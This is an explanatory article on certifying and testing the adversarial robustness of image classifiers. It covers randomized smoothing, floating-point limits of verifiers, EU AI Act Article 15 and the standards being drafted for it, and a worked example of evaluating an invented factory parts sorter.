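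Networks trained in this way still take a long time to verify. Across the six networks in the table, 2,994 of 60,000 images reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer. Those cases alone took about 35 days of computing time.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), builds a new classifier from an existing one without analysing the network's layers. The owner makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, classifies the copies and takes the majority answer. This procedure is called the smoothed classifier.

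If a noisy copy falls in the majority class with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then no change with an ℓ2 norm smaller than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula works because moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, and the old and new clouds overlap. The probability of the majority class can therefore only fall gradually. In the worst case, it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(t) is the share of the bell curve below t. In the example, the probability stays at 75% or more after a change of 0.3 and cannot reach 50% until the change is 0.64.

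The guarantee is probabilistic, since the owner has to estimate p from a sample. Suppose 930 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same class. If the true probability were 0.9 or lower, a result this high would occur less than once in 1,000 trials, so the owner can claim a radius of 0.64 with 99.9% confidence. Larger radii need many more copies. Even if all 1,000 copies agreed, the owner could claim a radius of only about 1.23 with the same confidence. If 100,000 copies all agreed, the radius would rise to about 1.91.

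The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. The original network may still fail on a tiny change, so the owner has to deploy the voting procedure and run many predictions per image. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also hides the object and tends to lower p.

An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 is also fairly small. An ℓ∞ attack that changes every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, well outside the guarantee.

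Developers can also build the limit into the network. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the ℓ2 distance between two outputs never exceeds the distance between the two images. The gap between two logits then changes by at most √2 times the size of the image change, so a margin of 0.5 guarantees a radius of 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, after a single prediction. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales this design to billion-parameter models. On ImageNet, it reports improvements over earlier work of 3% at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 and 8% at a budget of 1. Proofs of this kind can therefore cover models that are too large for branch and bound on ordinary networks.

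### Tiny camera movements and rounded numbers

A proof of robustness covers one image and one stated set of changes to it. For a new photograph, the owner has to run the verifier again or use the certified accuracy on the test set to estimate how likely the model is to be both correct and robust.

Most proofs cover only changes within a norm budget, which leaves out fog, rotation and missing backgrounds. Verifiers can handle other changes if someone can describe them mathematically. One VNN-COMP benchmark, MetaRoom, covers small camera movements in indoor scenes, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 93 of its 100 tasks. But the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, far smaller than those of a real robot.

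Proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds after every operation, so its result can depend on the order of the operations. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so two copies of the same network can disagree on an image close to a class boundary.

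In 2025, some counterexamples submitted to VNN-COMP caused an error on one machine but not on another, and the organisers published two sets of results. In 2026, they checked every counterexample with a fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the program that submitted the counterexample still received its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another program's proof.

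Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the difference can be much larger if someone has tampered with the network. They built networks whose behaviour depended on the hardware and software running them. Each verifier they tested, including β-CROWN, missed the harmful behaviour in at least some of these networks because it bounded the exact calculation, which differed from the one the deployed network performed.

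For an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny, so a proof with a wide margin is less likely to fail than one that barely succeeds. An owner who downloaded the weights from a stranger has less reason to trust either kind of proof. Szász and colleagues expect interval methods to be reliable if the deployed system always performs its operations in the same order and the verifier follows that order and the system's rounding rules exactly, but they do not offer a verifier that solves the problem.

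## Article 15 of the EU AI Act and evaluation before release

From December 2027, Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require companies that sell certain AI systems in the European Union to make them accurate, robust and secure. It lists adversarial examples among the threats that developers must address. The law sets no minimum score, so a company can't look up whether a robust accuracy of 62%, for example, is enough. The company must decide which failures matter for its product, choose tests and limits to match, and be able to justify those choices.

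### What the article requires

*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use.

Article 15 covers ordinary faults and deliberate attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. For an image classifier, these problems would include a dirty lens or poor light. Paragraph 5 covers unauthorised attempts to change the system's behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components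 and adversarial examples.

The article therefore treats resistance to adversarial examples as cybersecurity, while machine learning researchers usually call it robustness. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, try to connect the legal and technical terms and identify shortcomings in the legal text. A company needs separate evidence for paragraphs 4 and 5, because tests on corrupted images provide none for paragraph 5 and gradient attacks provide little for paragraph 4.

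### Which classifiers are high-risk, and from when

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the dates and some of the definitions. EUR-Lex lists this amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

| Route | Example | Date |
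|---|---|---|
| A use listed in Annex III of the Act | Identifying people remotely by their faces | 2 December 2027 |
| A product, or a safety component of one, under the laws in Annex I, Section A, if the product needs third-party assessment | A classifier that diagnoses disease from X-rays | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, now in Annex I, Section B | A camera that stops a press when it detects a hand | Matching rules under machinery law by 2 August 2028 |

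Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation.

Annex III systems originally had to comply by 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed the date because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. A system on the market before its new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

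The amendment also links Article 15 to the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Since adversarial examples appear in the cybersecurity paragraph, some companies may be able to satisfy that part of Article 15 through their general security work, which may or may not include a gradient attack on the classifier.

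### Standards in progress

A company can show that it complies by following harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these standards can give a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume that a system built to the standards meets the legal requirements those standards cover. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards on accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and several other subjects.

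Most of this work is unfinished. In July 2026, a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed the quality management standard EN 18286 as published and the cybersecurity and computer vision standards as under development. The robustness standard is further behind. An earlier plan from DIN, the German standards body, combined accuracy and robustness in one document, *AI trustworthiness framework* Part 2. DIN now has a separate project for each, and both began on 4 August 2026. That leaves about 16 months before the first deadline, though the committee can presumably reuse work from the combined document.

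CEN's draft standard on cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026. According to DIN, it covers adversarial examples and provides objective criteria for deciding whether a protective measure adequately achieves a given goal. Such criteria could give developers something closer to a pass mark than the law does, but someone would still have to set the goal for each product.

CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial Intelligence - Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (2026) defines metrics and requires developers to compute them reproducibly. It describes accuracy as a measurement made at one time, under defined test conditions, that does not guarantee stable performance elsewhere. CEN lists March 2027 as the standard's publication date. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the comment stage goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update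 on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments will then go into the next version, so a first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

Two other documents give guidance on methods. ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Its second part explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which include the verifiers in VNN-COMP. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* would adopt that part unchanged as a European standard. The other document, AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), comes from the US standards agency NIST and classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It gives a company a list of threats to consider and a common vocabulary for describing them. For attacks on a finished classifier,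 it names adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the most promising defences, and discusses their drawbacks.

### An invented parts sorter

This example uses an invented product and is not legal advice. A company sells a camera system that photographs metal brackets on a conveyor belt. A classifier labels each bracket "good", "cracked" or "wrong part", and a mechanical arm removes any bracket not labeled "good".

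This system may not be high-risk, though the tests are useful either way. Under the amended Act, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control is not a safety component, so a system that sorts decorative brackets is probably excluded. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component. If the brackets support scaffolding, or the camera also stops the arm when a hand appears, the company would need a lawyer to classify the product.

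The company starts by listing the harms. A missed crack could injure someone, a false alarm wastes a good bracket, and a wrong part can jam the next machine. Suppose the factory photographs 10,000 parts a day, of which 9,900 are good brackets, 50 are cracked brackets and 50 are wrong parts. If the classifier misses 1% of the cracks, one cracked bracket gets through every two days on average.

Overall accuracy would hide this harm. A program that labels every bracket "good" is 99% accurate on a normal day's production. The CEN-CENELEC draft therefore requires a correction when classes are unbalanced, such as averaging the accuracies of the individual classes. This program's average is (100% + 0% + 0%)/3, or 33%.

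### Choosing corruptions and budgets

The operating conditions determine which corruptions to test. Suppose the belt moves at 0.5 metres per second and the camera's exposure lasts one millisecond. Each bracket then moves 0.5 millimetres during the exposure, which blurs the picture by 5 pixels at 10 pixels per millimetre. If workers double the exposure time to compensate for a fading lamp, the blur doubles to 10 pixels. The company therefore tests motion blur up to 10 pixels, along with dim light, dust on the lens and compression in the camera's software. The fog and snow corruptions in ImageNet-C have little relevance to a factory.

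For the attack tests, the company has to decide who could change the images and what they would gain. A supplier who wants to sell faulty brackets would want the classifier to label cracked ones "good", so the attack should aim for that label. The supplier can mark the brackets but can't normally edit the pictures, so the company tests patches that imitate stickers or oil stains. An intruder on the factory network might be able to mark the brackets and edit the pictures, so the company also tests small changes to all pixels.

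The budget for small changes must leave the crack visible. Suppose the faintest crack the system must detect is 12 brightness steps darker than the metal around it. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, an attacker can brighten the crack by 4 steps and darken the metal by 4, which leaves a difference of 4 steps. At 6/255, the attacker can erase the crack, and "good" becomes a reasonable answer. The 8/255 budget of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard would therefore be unfair here. Even at 4/255, the company should ask its inspectors whether they can still see the cracks in a sample of the attacked images.

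### Limits and sample sizes

The company writes down its limits before it runs the tests, because it would otherwise be tempted to accept whatever score the model gets. Under normal conditions, the classifier may miss at most 1% of cracks and reject at most 3% of good brackets, and each corruption has separate limits. Under attack at 4/255, the classifier must still identify at least 55% of cracked brackets correctly. The 55% figure is a judgement that depends on how well the factory protects the camera's connection and whether anyone inspects the brackets later.

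A test on a sample gives only an estimate, so each limit needs a margin. If the classifier withstands the attacks on 620 of 1,000 independent images, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

0.62 ± 1.96 · √(0.62 · 0.38 / 1,000) = 0.62 ± 0.03

The interval runs from 59% to 65%, so the model passes the 55% limit but would not clearly pass a limit of 60%. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 2,300 images. The interval includes only the uncertainty from the choice of images, not the chance that a better attack would find more failures.

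For rare failures, the company can calculate how likely a test with no failures would be if the true failure rate were too high. If the classifier missed exactly 1% of cracks, the chance of no misses in 300 independent images would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. No misses in 300 images is good evidence that the rate is below about 1%, but a rate of 0.9% would still be plausible. In general, no failures in *n* images gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If the classifier misses one crack, the company needs at least 473 images to claim a rate below 1% with the same confidence.

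The images also have to be independent. Suppose the company has ten photographs of each of 30 cracked brackets, and the classifier gets all ten of a bracket's photographs right or all ten wrong. The 300 photographs then contain only as much information as 30, and a test with no misses would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 9.5%.

Comparing two versions of a model requires paired results on the same images. Suppose the new version withstands the attack on 640 of the 1,000 images and the old one on 620. If the new version fixed 60 failures and introduced 40, the improvement is 2 percentage points, with an interval of about ±2. If it fixed 150 and introduced 130, the improvement is the same but the interval widens to about ±3.3, so the new version may be no better.

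### Cheap tests first

The company runs the fastest tests first because a failure can make the slower ones unnecessary. FGSM needs one gradient per image, so 1,000 images take 5 seconds if each gradient takes 5 milliseconds. PGD with 100 steps and five restarts needs 500 gradients per image and takes about 42 minutes. If FGSM reduces robust accuracy below 55%, the company can stop and repair the model, since further attacks can only lower the score.

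A sensible order would be:

1. Accuracy on clean images for each class, shift, supplier and camera.
2. The chosen corruptions, each at several measured strengths.
3. FGSM and a short PGD run.
4. A longer attack suite that includes a query-only attack, with checks that the attacks work.
5. Searches for failing groups and shortcuts, and an attack tailored to any defence the model contains.

AutoAttack doesn't work here without changes, because its targeted loss needs at least four classes and the sorter has three. The company can instead use the logit for "good" minus the logit for "cracked" as the loss. It should also run the attack once with an unlimited perturbation budget, which should reduce accuracy to zero.

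The company should begin its search for shortcuts with how it collected the pictures. If engineers photographed most of the cracked brackets on a laboratory tray, the classifier may have learned to recognise the tray, as the COVID-19 classifiers learned to recognise the source of an X-ray. Photographing the same cracked brackets on the belt would test this, and pictures from a second factory could reveal other shortcuts. If the company started from a downloaded network, it should also search for trojans, since Article 15 mentions poisoned components.

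The company should tune the model on a separate set of development images and keep the release set for the final test, because repeatedly adjusting a model after seeing its score gradually fits it to the test set. Even with a fresh set each time, repeated attempts can produce a lucky pass. A classifier that misses exactly 1% of cracks has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-image test. If the company tests 14 such versions on separate sets, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. The company should therefore report every attempt.

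### When the results conflict

Adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy, so the company may have to choose between two models that both meet its limits. Suppose it has tested them on 5,000 images of cracked brackets under normal conditions and attacked 1,000 of these:

| Measure | Current model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Cracks missed, normal images | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Good brackets rejected | 1.0% | 2.5% |
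| Cracks missed under attack at 4/255 | 38% | 20% |

If an attacker alters a share *a* of the pictures of cracked brackets, the current model misses 0.004 · (1 − *a*) + 0.38 · *a* of the cracks. The adversarially trained model misses 0.007 · (1 − *a*) + 0.20 · *a*. The adversarially trained model misses fewer cracks only if *a* is above 0.003/0.183, or about 1.6%. It also rejects about 150 more good brackets a day.

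A company whose cameras sit on a closed network could reasonably keep the current model. The calculation would favour the other model if strangers could easily reach the image feed. But an average is a poor guide if the attacker needs to succeed only once, for example to get one dangerous bracket past inspection. The company could then set a stricter limit on attacks, or protect the camera connection to make the attack impractical.

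A fail-safe plan, as Article 15 suggests, can ease the conflict. The sorter could send every bracket with a confidence below 90% to a human inspector. This works only if the confidence figures are honest, which the company can check with the expected calibration error, one of the metrics in the CEN-CENELEC draft. The tester groups predictions by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) · |accuracy in group m − average confidence in group m|

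where nₘ is the number of predictions in group *m* and *n* is the total. Suppose the model makes 100 predictions at 95% confidence and gets 90 right, and makes another 100 at 70% confidence and gets 70 right. The error is 0.5 · 0.05 + 0.5 · 0, or 0.025. The average conceals the fact that the model is overconfident exactly where no inspector would look. An attack can also make a wrong answer highly confident, so the company has to repeat the attack tests with the inspection rule in place.

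### Testing again after a change

Companies often compress a classifier before installing it on a small computer next to the camera. Quantisation, a common method, stores each weight with fewer digits. With 8 bits, weights between −1 and 1 are rounded to steps of about 0.0078, so each can change by up to 0.0039. If a logit adds up 1,000 such weights, each multiplied by an input of 1, the rounding errors mostly cancel and typically change the logit by about 0.07, but in the worst case they would change it by 3.9. Most answers will stay the same, but brackets close to a class boundary may get a different label.

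The company therefore has to test the compressed model. Rounding inside that model can mask its gradients, so the tester should prepare altered images on the original network, or approximate the rounding when computing gradients, and then test the images on the compressed model. A proof of robustness for the original network does not automatically apply to the compressed one.

A new lens, lamp or image-processing program can change the pictures as much as compression changes the model. After each change, the company should at least repeat the tests that take little compute and run saved images that fooled earlier versions. These images can quickly show that an old weakness remains, but the company has to start a full attack again on the new model because it may have different weaknesses.

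The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided the results meet the plan's criteria. The company in the example could do the same internally by deciding now what a retrained sorter must achieve before it replaces the old one.

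The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, also recommends test data independent of the training data, and results for relevant patient groups with confidence intervals. It lists data poisoning and model evasion among the security threats to consider. These are recommendations, and like Article 15 they set no general pass mark. But the FDA examines the evidence for many devices before they go on sale, so a manufacturer has to justify its limits to an outside reviewer, which the makers of the parts sorter may never have to do.

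### Recording what was not tested

The German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS has published a checklist for Article 15, also titled *Article 15*. Its yes-or-no questions cover whether a developer has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and has recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A "yes" confirms that a report exists, but a developer could truthfully give that answer after running a single weak attack.

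A useful report lets another tester repeat the work. It identifies the exact model file and software, and gives the source of the images, the threat model, the attack settings and the number of images used to calculate each percentage. It also includes the limits the company set in advance, the date it set them, and the results of versions that failed.

The company should list the gaps in its testing just as precisely. For the sorter, these might include brackets from a second supplier, blur above 10 pixels, printed stickers under the factory's own lamps, and query-only attacks that use more than 5,000 queries per image. If the factory later changes supplier, its engineers will know that the reported miss rate doesn't cover the new brackets.
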